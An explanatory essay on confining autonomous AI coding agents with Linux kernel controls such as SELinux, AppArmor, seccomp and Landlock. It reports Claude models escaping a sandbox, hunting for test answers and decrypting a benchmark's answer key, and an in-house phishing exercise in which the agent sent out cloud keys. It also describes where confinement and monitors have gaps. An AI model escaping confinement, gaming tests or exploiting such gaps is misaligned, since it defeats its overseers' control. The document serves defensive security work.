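# Mandatory Access Control as a Backstop for Autonomous AI Agents

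## Why a barrier might ignore what an agent intends

Mandatory access control (MAC) restricts what programs can do on a computer. An administrator writes the rules, the core of the operating system enforces them, and neither the restricted program nor the person who started it can change them. The idea took shape in military computing in the 1970s. Its best-known forms on Linux are SELinux and AppArmor, and a related tool, seccomp, limits which requests a program can make to the operating system. Developers now use tools like these to restrict AI agents, which are language models that run commands and use tools to pursue a task over many steps.

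Mandatory access control rules are intent-blind, meaning that their decisions depend on who acts, on what and with which operation, but not on why. This is uncontroversial for ordinary software, which has no reasons to consider. An agent, however, often writes out its reasoning before it acts. That reasoning may be mistaken, planted by somebody else, or a poor explanation of what the model actually does, so a barrier might ignore it even though it seems to be useful evidence. The arguments for ignoring motive also long predate AI agents.

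### From a line of text to an open file

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from allied countries, describes an agentic system as a language model combined with tools, outside data sources, memory and a planning workflow. The model only produces output for other software to act on. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) sort agents by whether they act by calling the programming interfaces of particular applications, typing commands, or operating the screen with simulated clicks. A coding agent mostly types commands. A surrounding program passes each command the model writes to a shell (the program that runs typed commands) and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next command.

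The command can access files, the network or other programs only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file or a network connection, for example, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel either carries out the request or returns an error. Ubuntu's *syscalls* manual page defines the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel".

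That makes the kernel an attractive place for a check, more so for agents than for most software. In its security guidance for coding agents, NVIDIA recommends operating-system-level controls partly because such tools execute arbitrary code by design. A filter that reads the agent's commands may have only the name of a script to check, one the agent wrote a minute earlier, while the kernel receives every request the script makes.

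By default, the kernel grants many of an agent's requests. Each running program, or process, carries numbers that identify a user and one or more groups. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a new process inherits copies of its parent's numbers, and the kernel uses them to decide what the process may do. When a user logs in and starts an agent from a shell, the shell, the agent and any commands the agent starts all carry her user number. If one of those commands tries to open her private keys or her tax return, the kernel compares that number with the file's owner, finds a match and opens the file. The credentials don't record that a model chose the command. Gong and colleagues describe agents as holding permissions comparable to those of their users, which is roughly true of anything started from a terminal without further precautions.

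### Who can change the rules

Ordinary file permissions are a form of discretionary access control. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines discretionary controls as those that the creator of an object may change. A user, or any program running under her user ID, can open one of her private files to everyone on the machine with one short command.

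*The Inevitability of Failure* (Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues, 1998), a paper from the US National Security Agency, provides the clearest contrast between discretionary and mandatory control. They call a policy mandatory when a security administrator tightly controls both its logic and the attributes it attaches to users, programs and files. They object to discretionary controls partly because a single careless act by one user can undo the protection. They add that even when a user is careful and has set every permission correctly, an application can still change those permissions without her approval or knowledge. The same argument applies when the application is an AI agent.

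Mandatory rules are harder to enforce on a personal computer, where the user and the administrator are the same person. Loscocco and colleagues thought the rules still helped there, because they can separate the user's ordinary role from her role as administrator and run untrustworthy software only in the ordinary one. That separation is important for an agent on a laptop, because the rules no longer constrain the agent if it can obtain administrator rights or persuade its user to lend them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance flatly prohibits agents from modifying their own privileges.

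### What the enforcer has to be like

The classic requirements for the enforcing mechanism come from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel therefore assumed an adversary who already had a legitimate account and could write and run his own programs. A locked building would not stop such a person, and an agent with a shell is in much the same position.

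The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which uses a table with a row for every subject (a user or a program) and a column for every object (a file, a device, another program). Each cell lists the permitted operations, such as read, write or execute. Whenever a subject refers to an object, the reference monitor looks up the cell, which doesn't record the subject's purpose, and allows or refuses the operation.

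Anderson set three conditions on any real mechanism that plays this part:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the checker has escaped it.
- It must always be invoked. If the checks are off for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same conditions.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that the other two conditions hold.

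Anderson then applied them to Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the day. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own region of memory, as a reference monitor might, but programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory checks off. If the operating system itself counted as the checker, then the checker had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which Anderson judged far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times. He added that when testers fail to break into a system, its security is still unknown.

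The Linux kernel is many times larger than GCOS III, and SELinux and AppArmor run inside it. *OAMAC* (Mohammed and Orak, 2026), which proposes a new kind of mandatory control on Linux, states that both it and existing frameworks assume an uncompromised kernel. By Anderson's standard, then, nobody has verified the software that would confine an agent today. How much this matters in practice is disputed and depends on how good agents are at finding flaws.

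Anderson's concept also assumes that the system can always identify the user it is dealing with. An agent that runs under its user's ID breaks this assumption, because the two share one row in the table. Before any mandatory rule can apply to the agent alone, the system must label the agent's processes separately from the user's.

The agent's row should contain only the privileges its job requires. This is the principle of least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, and it applies to every program and every user. The main reason they gave was that it limits the damage from accident or error. That reason doesn't depend on there being an attacker, which is partly why the principle applies so easily to software that may simply be wrong.

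Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, access should be denied unless it is explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that people notice when a necessary permission is missing because something stops working, whereas a missing prohibition goes unnoticed until something goes wrong. This matters for agents because more capable models are better at finding routes around "restrictions nobody thought to write down", according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026.

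The Australian guidance has a scenario in which both principles would have helped. An organization gives an agent broad write access to the file system so that it can install security patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. A stricter rule would have let the agent write where patches go but not to the logs, so it could not have changed them even if it was fooled by an innocent-sounding request.

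### Why the check sits beneath the application

Agent products already contain checks, such as prompts that ask the user for approval and lists of allowed commands. These are not enough, for a reason Loscocco and colleagues gave in 1998 about the applications of that time. Any access check inside an application has a part that decides and a part that enforces the decision. An attacker can tamper with either part, or with the policy file and other inputs to the decision. An attacker can also impersonate the part that decides or bypass the part that enforces. The application cannot rule out these attacks by itself, because it depends on the operating system to protect its files and memory.

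Loscocco and colleagues' best example was Java, whose designers had built a sandbox, a restricted environment for code from the web, into the language system. The sandbox relied on the local file system to protect its own code and policy files. Parts of Java also ran as native code, outside the language's safety checks. Loscocco and colleagues called security efforts of this sort a "fortress built upon sand", a phrase they borrowed from another writer.

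Agents have had similar failures. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of flaws in its coding agent, Claude Code, including three that let code run before the user had consented. Anthropic fixed these in the application by delaying the dangerous step until after consent. Application checks can therefore be improved, which is consistent with the 1998 argument that they need a barrier beneath them for the cases in which they fail.

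Loscocco and colleagues also stressed that the lower layer is not sufficient. They wrote that a highly secure operating system would still need application-specific security on top, and that some problems are better solved in the application. They mention an electronic commerce system that requires a digital signature on each transaction. A kernel can't apply that rule by itself because transactions are defined in the application.

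### Three sources of harm and one refusal

Anthropic sorts the risks of its agents into three categories by where the harm begins. User misuse covers both malice and carelessness, such as when someone has the agent run a destructive command they don't understand. Model misbehavior occurs when the agent takes a harmful action that no one asked for. External attack includes prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the agent reads and the agent follows them.

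Model misbehavior need not look hostile. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and identify the benchmark they were taking to decrypt its answer key. Any intention behind these actions was something like helpfulness.

Most defenses depend heavily on which of these sources is behind a harmful action. Better training might stop a model from overreaching but do little about a user who means harm, and a scanner for planted instructions is no use when the user typed the instruction herself. These differences don't matter at the kernel. Suppose the harmful step is to read a file of passwords. A careless user may have asked for it, the model may have decided it needed the passwords to get a test running, or a web page may have contained an instruction to fetch them. In each case a process with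 the same credentials makes the same system call on the same file, and a rule that blocks access to the file refuses the call. Anthropic makes this point about credentials that never enter the sandbox, and an internal phishing exercise gave it a practical reason to. Loscocco and colleagues had said that the distinction between flawed and malicious software was "not particularly important" to their argument.

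Mandatory access control is interesting for AI safety because its rules take effect without anyone first having to settle whether a model is misaligned or whether its written reasoning is honest.

Mohammed and Orak point out that Linux's mandatory controls normally ignore how a process came to run, as well as the motive behind it. The controls therefore treat an administrator's shell that an intruder opened over the network the same as one opened at the keyboard. Mohammed and Orak regard this as a gap to fill.

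Gong and colleagues object to access rules that ignore intent. Deleting a file is harmless when the user has named that file and possibly disastrous when she hasn't, so a rule that always allows or always forbids deletion will be wrong in one of the two cases. Their system, CSAgent, ties each rule to a particular function and user intent. Developers write the rules in advance, and at run time a language model infers the intent from the user's request. In their tests, CSAgent blocked more than 99.36 percent of attacks, increased running time by 6.83 percent and reduced usefulness by 9.33 percent.

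The objection is sound. But CSAgent's precision depends on assuming that the user's instructions are benign and that the agent's surrounding software is trustworthy, so it does not address deliberate misuse by the user. It also brings a language model back into the decision. A kernel rule does not depend on a benign user or on a model's reading of the request, but it blocks some harmless actions.

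### The last layer

Anthropic's first safeguard for Claude Code was asking the user to approve each risky action. Users approved roughly 93 percent of the prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. One substitute is a learned monitor, a trained model that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and judges whether to allow, flag or stop each action. Claude Code's auto mode uses such a monitor, which misses about 17 percent of overeager actions by Anthropic's figures. An agent control protocol is a fixed arrangement of checks, often including a learned monitor, for running an agent that its operators do not fully trust.

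A backstop is a barrier meant to hold after training, monitoring and human approval have all failed. In Anthropic's words, "The deterministic boundary is what gets hit when everything probabilistic misses." "Deterministic" means only that the same request always gets the same answer, so if the rule is badly written or the kernel has a flaw, the answer will be wrong every time. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially those that are logically impossible to defeat, can create false confidence in the whole system.

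The question is what such a barrier can guarantee about an agent whose aims nobody has verified, how much useful work it prevents, how much administrative labor it requires, and which harms it leaves to other defenses. Much depends on what the rules can express, which varies considerably among Linux mechanisms.

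## How SELinux, AppArmor and seccomp decide

When an agent's command makes a system call to access a file or connection, the kernel applies up to three checks. It first runs the process's seccomp filter, if there is one, and then checks ordinary permissions. Finally, it runs the Linux Security Modules (LSM) checks, which are placed throughout the kernel and let SELinux, AppArmor or a newer mechanism called Landlock refuse the operation. A request has to pass every check, so adding a mechanism can reduce an agent's access but not expand it.

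Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux* explains that when ordinary permissions refuse a request, the kernel skips the SELinux rules and SELinux logs nothing. An administrator who reads the SELinux log to learn what an agent has been trying to do will therefore miss those attempts.

Suppose Ana runs a coding agent under her own user ID in /home/ana/project. One of the agent's commands tries to open /home/ana/.aws/credentials, which holds the keys to her cloud account, and then send the contents to a host on the internet. Whether a mechanism can stop either step depends mostly on what information it has when it decides.

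### Seccomp

Seccomp lets a process give the kernel a small program, called a filter, which the kernel runs on every later system call. The filter works from the call's number and the argument values that the calling program passes in processor registers.

Seccomp's main purpose is to reduce how much of the kernel a program can reach, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*. Linux offers many system calls that a given program never uses. A coding agent, for example, has no reason to load a kernel module or mount a disk. A filter can refuse those calls, which also puts any bugs in them out of the agent's reach.

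For each call the filter returns a verdict. From most to least severe, the kernel can:

- kill the whole process
- kill only the thread that made the call
- send the process a signal
- return an error number that the filter's author chose
- pass the call to a supervising program, which decides
- pass the call to a tracer, a program that works like a debugger
- log the call and carry it out
- carry it out without logging

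If a process has several seccomp filters and they return different actions, the kernel applies the most severe one. The choice between killing a process and returning an error matters more with agents than with most software, because an agent can read the error message and try something else.

A filter also has to check which calling convention the program is using, since the same number can stand for different system calls under different conventions. On a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine, number 2 opens a file under the native convention and creates a new process under the older 32-bit one. The Linux kernel documentation describes omitting this check as the biggest pitfall in using seccomp.

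Seccomp cannot protect Ana's credential file by name. A program that opens a file stores the file's name in its own memory and passes the address in a register, so the filter receives only a number that doesn't identify the file. Some older tools for intercepting system calls read the name from memory, but another thread of the same program could swap in a different name after the check and before the kernel used it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use attack. Seccomp prevents it by forbidding filters to follow addresses.

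The destination of a network connection also sits in memory, so a filter can't distinguish one host from another either. It can use arguments that are plain numbers. For instance, it can tell whether a program is opening a file to read or to write, and whether it is asking for an internet socket or a local one. (A socket is a program's end of a connection.)

Child processes inherit the filter. They can add stricter filters if the existing one allows the system calls needed to do so, but they can't remove any. This suits agents well because the program that runs the agent's commands can install a filter once, and it will then apply to every command, script and subprocess.

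A process without administrator rights must turn on no_new_privs before installing a seccomp filter. This setting prevents the process and its children from gaining privileges by starting a program such as sudo. Otherwise, a user could run a privileged program under a filter that made some of its system calls fail, and perhaps trick it into doing something harmful. The setting also closes one common route by which an agent could gain administrator rights.

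Seccomp is a system call filter and not, strictly speaking, mandatory access control. A program can choose its own filter without an administrator, and the filter doesn't distinguish protected files or trusted programs from others. The Linux kernel documentation says that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and suggests combining it with other hardening and possibly an LSM.

### SELinux

SELinux attaches a label to every process, file and network port. Chromium's *SELinux in ChromeOS* lists a label's four parts as user, role, type and range. Most policy rules are based on the type. On a Red Hat system, the web server Apache runs with the type httpd_t, and the pages it serves have the type httpd_sys_content_t. A process's type is also called its domain.

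The administrator's policy consists largely of rules that connect the types of processes to the types of objects. This is type enforcement. A typical rule, slightly shortened, looks like this:

```
allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t:file { open read getattr };
```

The rule allows a process of type httpd_t to open and read a file of type httpd_sys_content_t and look up its attributes, such as its size. The word "file" before the braces limits the rule to ordinary files, so directories with the same type need a separate rule. The rule does not specify the file's name or who started the server.

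If no rule allows an operation, the kernel refuses it. Red Hat's policy has no rule that lets Apache use files of the type normally found in /tmp, so an intruder who takes over the web server still cannot read them. SELinux also has no default superuser, according to a textbook chapter from Pearson, so even a process running as root, normally the all-powerful administrator account on Linux, needs an allow rule.

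An administrator can use this to separate an agent from its user. The agent's processes need their own type, say agent_t, and the policy has to assign it to them.

#### Changing domain

A process normally keeps its parent's type. It can change type when it starts a new program, a change SELinux calls a domain transition. Red Hat's *SELinux Contexts* uses the example of a user changing her password. Her shell must not be able to write to /etc/shadow, where Linux keeps the encrypted passwords, but the passwd program must. The passwd program file therefore has the type passwd_exec_t, and running it changes the process's type to one that can write to /etc/shadow.

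The policy must grant three permissions before a process can change domains by running a program. The old domain must be allowed to execute the program file, the file must be an approved entry point to the new domain, and the old domain must be allowed to transition to the new one. A further rule can make the change automatic. NSA's *SELinux Security Policy Abstractions* describes entry points and automatic transitions as parts of the policy configuration, so they are set by the administrator rather than the program.

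An administrator would label the agent's program file agent_exec_t and write a transition from Ana's shell to agent_t. Everything the agent starts, including a script it just wrote, stays in agent_t unless the policy provides another transition. Any such transition deserves scrutiny because it might lead to a domain with more access.

If the agent is a script, Ana might start it by typing the name of an interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, followed by the script. The kernel then starts the interpreter, so the script's label doesn't trigger the transition, and the agent stays in the domain of Ana's shell.

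#### Categories

Types alone do not separate two agents that do the same job. If both run as agent_t, a rule that lets one read its working files also lets it read the other's. The last part of the label, the range, separates them with numbered categories.

Container systems use categories to separate containers, which are programs packaged with their own files and run apart from the rest of the machine. Container processes generally share one type and their files share another, but the container software also assigns each container its own pair of categories and puts the same pair on its files. A process can use a file only if it has all of the file's categories. A container with categories 101 and 507 therefore can't read the files of a container with 33 and 912, although the type rule would allow it. With 1,024 categories there are 523,776 pairs, so one machine can keep many agents apart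 without a new type for each.

#### Enforcing and permissive modes

All of this applies when SELinux is in enforcing mode, the default. In permissive mode, the kernel makes the same decisions and logs what it would have refused, but lets the operation go ahead. Administrators use permissive mode to develop policies because the log shows which permissions a program needs while the program keeps running.

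An administrator can switch the whole system or a single domain to permissive mode with one command. A permissive domain is easy to overlook because the system can still report that it is enforcing. If agent_t is left permissive after testing, it can do anything that ordinary permissions allow. Red Hat advises caution with permissive domains for this reason.

### AppArmor

AppArmor's rules are easier to read because they name files by their paths. The unit of policy is a profile, which lists what a program may do. An administrator writes it as text, and a tool compiles it and loads it into the kernel. A simplified profile for Ana's agent might be:

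```
profile coding-agent /usr/bin/coding-agent {
  /usr/** rix,
  /home/ana/project/** rw,
  network inet stream peer=(ip=198.51.100.20 port=443),
}
```

The first line names the profile and the program it applies to. The second lets the agent read anything under /usr and run the programs there, and the third lets it read and write in the project directory. The network rule permits connections to one address and port. The agent can't access anything the profile leaves out, including the credential file. A real profile would need more lines, for instance to look up host names.

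The AppArmor project's manual page for version 5.0 describes several modes. In enforce mode, the default, the kernel refuses whatever the profile doesn't grant and logs the refusal. Complain mode corresponds to SELinux's permissive mode, except that explicit deny rules still take effect. Kill mode refuses the operation and also kills the process.

AppArmor normally chooses a profile when a program starts, by comparing the program's path with the paths in the profiles. When several profiles match, it uses the most specific one, and if it can't choose between them, the program does not start.

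When the agent starts another program, letters in the rule that allows it determine which profile, if any, the new program runs under. In the profile above, the "i" in "rix" stands for inherit, so the new program runs under the agent's profile. A "p" switches to the new program's own profile, and a "c" switches to a child profile, written inside the parent's, that applies only when the parent starts the program. A "u" lets the new program run with no profile. This may be reasonable for a trusted helper in ordinary software, but it would be a serious mistake for a shell or Python, because the agent could have the unconfined interpreter do whatever the agent's own profile forbids.

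### When a file gets a new name

SELinux and AppArmor would both protect the credential file where it normally sits. They behave differently when somebody moves it.

SELinux stores the label with the file, so renaming the file doesn't change the label. If Ana moves her credentials into the project directory, the file keeps its old type and the agent still can't read it. The agent can't read it through a hard link either, since a hard link is a second name for the same file. Red Hat gives this as an advantage of labels, because a file can have several valid path names and the label removes the ambiguity.

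Under AppArmor, moving the file into the project directory exposes it to the agent, because the rule for that directory now covers it. The agent can't easily move it there itself, since AppArmor checks a rename against both the old name and the new one, and the profile gives the agent no rights over the old one. According to an older manual from Novell, which used to maintain AppArmor, a new hard link may carry only permissions that the original name also has. Neither safeguard applies when Ana moves the file herself, or when an unconfined program does it for her.

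Path-based rules have the advantage that they still apply after a program replaces a file. Many editors save by writing a new file and then giving it the old file's name. Under AppArmor, the rule for that name applies to the replacement. Under SELinux, the replacement normally takes its type from the directory it was created in. If the administrator labeled only the credential file and not the .aws directory around it, the file could lose its protection the first time Ana edited her keys.

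Copying defeats both label and path rules, because SELinux and AppArmor control access to files and do not track the information inside them. If a program that is allowed to read the keys writes them to a new file in the project directory, the copy gets the label or path rule for that directory.

### Landlock

SELinux and AppArmor need an administrator to install the policy, which is awkward for a developer who wants to run an agent on a laptop or a shared server. Landlock lets any program restrict itself without administrator rights. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains how it works.

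A program first declares which kinds of access it wants Landlock to handle, such as reading files, writing files or making network connections. It then adds rules for what to allow, such as "read and execute anything under /usr", and applies the whole set to itself with one system call. From that point, Landlock denies the declared kinds of access except where a rule allows them. The program can add restrictions later but can never remove them, and child processes it starts afterward inherit them.

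Landlock differs from mandatory access control as Loscocco and colleagues defined it, because no security administrator controls the policy. The difference matters less for an agent, because the program that launches the agent's commands can apply Landlock before the first command runs. The commands then run under rules that they didn't set and can't remove.

Landlock denies only the kinds of access that a program specifies, so omitting one can leave a gap. For example, the right to truncate a file is separate from the right to write to it. If a set of rules covers writing but not truncation, an agent can be left able to empty a file it can't write to. Salaün therefore strongly recommends granting or withholding the two rights together.

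Landlock cannot restrict some operations, including changing a file's permissions or owner. An agent running under Ana's user ID could make her private files accessible to every other user on the machine, even if Landlock prevented it from reading them. A seccomp filter can block permission changes because they have their own system calls, which the filter can refuse by number. But it would refuse those calls for every file, including project scripts that the agent may have a legitimate reason to make executable.

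Landlock also cannot make an exception within a directory. In a single set of rules, it allows access to a file if any rule for the directories above it allows that access. A program that grants an agent all of /home/ana cannot then exclude /home/ana/.aws, so it has to list only the directories the agent may use. AppArmor has deny rules for such cases, and under SELinux the administrator would give the .aws directory a different type.

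Like AppArmor, Landlock has to deal with files that move, so it doesn't let a process move or link a file into a directory where the file would gain access rights. Files that the process opened before restricting itself are exempt from the file rules, so a launcher has to avoid passing an open credential file to its child processes.

Landlock also offers less protection on older kernels, which lack its newer features. Salaün recommends a "best-effort" approach in which a program uses whatever the kernel supports. In the sample code, a program that finds no Landlock support prints a message and continues without it. That is sensible for a photo viewer, where some protection is better than none, but harder to defend for an agent, whose operator may be relying on the missing protection. The agent sandbox in *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) instead refuses to start if the kernel's version of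 Landlock is too old.

### Namespaces

Sandboxes for agents often also use namespaces, another Linux kernel feature, which people sometimes confuse with access control. A namespace gives a process its own view of some part of the system. For example, a process's mount namespace might contain only the project directory and a few system directories, and its network namespace might have no connection to the outside.

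SELinux, AppArmor, Landlock and seccomp allow or deny a process's requests, while a namespace changes which resources the process can see. If the agent's mount namespace does not include /home/ana/.aws, an attempt to open the credential file fails because the file does not exist in that namespace, so the kernel has no file to check against a policy. The namespace does not protect the files it includes, and only the other mechanisms can refuse access to those.

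Namespaces also need restrictions, because an ordinary process can create a user namespace without special rights and then holds every administrator privilege inside it. Those privileges don't extend to the rest of the system, but they let the process reach kernel code it otherwise couldn't, which makes any flaw in that code more dangerous. AppArmor can control the creation of user namespaces, and recent versions of Landlock can restrict which types of namespace a process may use and which privileges it may exercise.

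### Following the credential file

The agent's command first asks the kernel to open /home/ana/.aws/credentials for reading. Suppose the seccomp filter lets the agent open files, as it must for the agent to do any work. The filter has no access to the file's path, so it allows the request. The ordinary permissions let only Ana read the file, but the agent runs under her user ID, so they allow the request too.

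The LSM check is the first that can tell this file from any other:

- **SELinux.** The policy lets agent_t use files of one type, agent_work_t, which the administrator has given to the project directory. The .aws directory and its contents have another type, cloud_cred_t. No rule connects agent_t to cloud_cred_t, so the kernel refuses.
- **AppArmor.** The profile above lists /usr and the project directory. The credential file is in neither, so the kernel refuses.
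- **Landlock.** The launcher has handled reading and allowed it only under /usr and the project directory. The kernel refuses here too.

Each of these refusals depends on the policy being as narrow as described. On a typical Red Hat system, most files in a home directory share a single type. If the administrator had skipped the labeling and let agent_t read that general type to give the agent access to the project, SELinux would also have allowed the agent to read the keys.

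Suppose the agent has the keys anyway, perhaps because its task is to deploy something to Ana's cloud account. Its command tries to connect to an outside host on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, which the agent also needs to download packages.

Seccomp can block internet sockets, since the kind of socket is a plain number, but it can't block one host and allow another. If the agent needs any internet access, the filter has to allow them. Ordinary permissions don't help, because a remote host has no owner on Ana's machine and Linux lets any user make outgoing connections.

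The usual SELinux policy controls outgoing connections by port type, so a rule that lets agent_t connect to web ports covers every web server. Landlock's network rules also go by port, so they allow the connection too, whereas AppArmor 5.0's network rules can specify the destination address. The profile above allows only 198.51.100.20, and the kernel would refuse any other destination.

An address is still a rough stand-in for a host. A large service may use many addresses and change them often, and unrelated services may share one. Wang and Zheng point out that an agent with permission to reach a legitimate service may also be able to reach an attacker's endpoint at the same address. They therefore put decisions about hosts in a supervising program, using the seccomp verdict that hands a call over. The steps are:

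1. When the sandbox starts, the supervisor looks up the addresses of the permitted hosts and fixes them for the whole run.
2. When the agent's command tries to connect, the kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor.
3. The supervisor copies the destination out of the command's memory once and checks the copy against the permitted addresses.
4. If the destination is allowed, the supervisor makes the connection itself, on a duplicate of the command's socket and using its own copy of the address.

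The last step avoids the race that keeps seccomp filters from following pointers. The kernel doesn't reread the destination from the command's memory, so changing it there after the check has no effect. The supervisor can also send web traffic through a local proxy that checks the host and path of each request, but for encrypted traffic this works only if the command trusts a certificate that the sandbox supplies.

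The drawback is that the decision now depends on an ordinary program as well as the kernel, and by Anderson's standard that program becomes part of the security apparatus. Wang and Zheng limit this dependence by having Landlock and the seccomp filter handle all rules that don't need run-time information, such as rules about paths. They report that their sandbox adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command.

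Even a rule about hosts treats the two steps separately. Ana might want the agent to read her keys when it deploys and to use the internet when it downloads packages, but never to send anything out after reading the keys. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) observes that seccomp, AppArmor and Landlock don't automatically express such a rule, in which reading one file changes what a process may do next.

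### What happens without a special policy

Somebody had to write the policies in the example. On a freshly installed machine, the agent would usually succeed at both steps.

Even in enforcing mode, SELinux's standard policy restricts system services such as web servers much more than people's own sessions. According to Red Hat's *Managing confined and unconfined users*, all Linux users, including administrators, start out as the SELinux user unconfined_u, which has only minimal restrictions. Ana's shell runs in a domain named unconfined_t, and an agent she starts from it inherits that domain.

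The policy defines transitions that confine some programs, such as passwd, even when they start from an unconfined shell. It has no transition for a coding agent that Ana downloaded last week.

AppArmor's default is similar. The Linux kernel documentation's *AppArmor* page states that a process without a profile runs unconfined, with protection equivalent to ordinary permissions. Seccomp and Landlock restrict a process only if it, one of its ancestors or the software that launched it has requested restrictions. An agent with a built-in sandbox may request them for the commands it runs, but the operating system doesn't do so on the agent's behalf.

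The defaults are understandable because people use their shells for almost anything. A policy that allowed all of it would hardly restrict them, while a tighter one would constantly get in their way. But this reasoning applies to a person at a keyboard, and the kernel applies the same defaults to an agent because it can't distinguish the two. Mohammed and Orak note that administrators could in principle build separate SELinux domains for different ways of starting a shell, but few do because the rules multiply and the transitions between domains are fragile.

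Red Hat's policy includes some ready-made confined users. An administrator could assign Ana to one called user_u, whose sessions can't use sudo. That would limit the damage an agent could do to the system, but the agent and Ana would still share a domain, and the agent could still read her credential file.

Giving the agent its own Linux account and assigning that account to guest_u would help more. A guest_u account can run programs in its home directory but has no network access and no sudo. Ordinary permissions would then protect Ana's private files, since the agent would no longer have her user ID. The agent's commands could run under this account, but the part of the agent that contacts a language model over the internet would have to run elsewhere.

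The table compares the mechanisms, with namespaces included for contrast.

| Mechanism | What it decides on | Who sets the rules | What it refuses by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp | The number of the system call and its plain numerical arguments; no file names or network addresses | The program itself or whatever launched it | Nothing until a process has a filter; then whatever the filter's author chose |
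| SELinux | The labels of the process and the object, the kind of object and the operation | The administrator | Everything without an allow rule, for confined domains; very little for ordinary users' sessions |
| AppArmor | The process's profile, the path of the file and the operation; for networks, the address and port | The administrator | Everything the profile leaves out; nothing extra for programs without a profile |
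| Landlock | The directory that holds the file, or the network port, and the operation | The program itself or whatever launched it, without administrator rights | Nothing until a process restricts itself; then the kinds of access it chose to handle, except where a rule allows them |
| Namespaces | Nothing; they determine which files, networks and processes exist for a program | The program itself or whatever launched it, sometimes with administrator rights | Nothing; they hide resources and do not rule on requests |

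## The case for fixed rules enforced by the kernel

Anthropic, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Red Hat, which build or host agents, have decided that an agent should not be able to do everything its user can. They now ship or recommend barriers that the operating system enforces, and they give similar reasons. All four sell products that customers will trust more with such a barrier, so their accounts of what went wrong are more persuasive than their assurances.

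### What an agent tends to do and what it can do

Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Training and other safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the potential damage keeps growing because people give more capable agents more access. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. That level of access had since become routine.

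Training, classifiers and system prompts (standing instructions to the model) make harmful actions less likely. In Anthropic's words, they shape "what the agent tends to do, not what it is theoretically capable of doing." They can work very well. On a prompt injection benchmark from the AI security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1 percent of single attempts. When they could adapt over 100 attempts, the figure rose to 5 or 6 percent. If a kernel rule denies the agent access to a file, the kernel refuses every request for it, no matter how many times the agent tries.

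Because the rule ignores motive, Ana can write it without knowing whether her coding agent is honest, confused or following planted instructions. A monitor would have to recognize each of these from the agent's behavior, whereas Ana only needs to know which files and destinations the task requires. That can be hard too, but she can work it out before the agent runs and check her answer by running the task. Her answer stays valid if the next model hides its reasons better, at least until a model can attack the kernel.

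Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux and a container platform, argues that companies need "something the large language model (LLM) cannot negotiate with", because a model can reason its way around guardrails that themselves rely on a model's judgment. It adds that banks and telephone companies want to show auditors that an agent could not have reached a particular resource, "not just that it probably didn't." An access rule can support that claim if it was in force at the time and the kernel worked as designed, but a classifier with a known miss rate cannot.

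NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* adds that attackers often get past an application's command checks by using a permitted tool to run a forbidden one. Kernel rules apply to both tools.

NVIDIA calls three controls mandatory, meaning only that everyone should have them:

- blocking network connections except to known destinations
- blocking writes outside the agent's workspace
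- blocking writes to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are

NVIDIA only recommends blocking reads outside the workspace. It is stricter about writes because a program that can write to certain files, such as one the user's shell runs at startup, can get code to run later outside the sandbox. The third control has the same purpose, and NVIDIA would not let even the user's approval override it.

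### The phishing exercise

The best evidence for the argument comes from a controlled exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026. A researcher playing the attacker emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, with a request that looked like ordinary collaboration, roughly "can you run this for me?" The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the file of Amazon cloud keys in the employee's home directory, the same file Ana's agent sought, and send its contents to an outside address.

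The employee launched Claude Code with the prompt. Across 25 runs of it, Claude completed the theft 24 times.

Anthropic attributes the result to the source of the instruction. Its model-level defenses look for departures from what the user wants, but here the user had typed the request herself, so a classifier had no anomaly to detect. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the same script. It concluded that only defenses in the environment work in this situation, namely network controls that block the transmission whatever its purpose and file restrictions that prevent the agent from reading the keys.

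The 24 out of 25 result comes from one prompt, so it is weak evidence of how often Claude would fall for phishing in general. Anthropic also didn't report a matching set of runs with the barriers in place. It based its conclusion on how the mechanisms work, which is reasonable, since a process that can't open a file can't send it anywhere.

The word "only" is harder to defend. A reviewer could treat any transfer of credentials to an unfamiliar host as suspicious, no matter who asked for it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, has an optional reviewing model that checks for data theft and for attempts to find credentials. But that reviewer judges only actions that would already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox, so it too depends on a boundary. Its policy also lets some high-risk actions proceed if the user has sufficiently authorized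 them, and a user who has just pasted in the attacker's instructions may appear to have done so.

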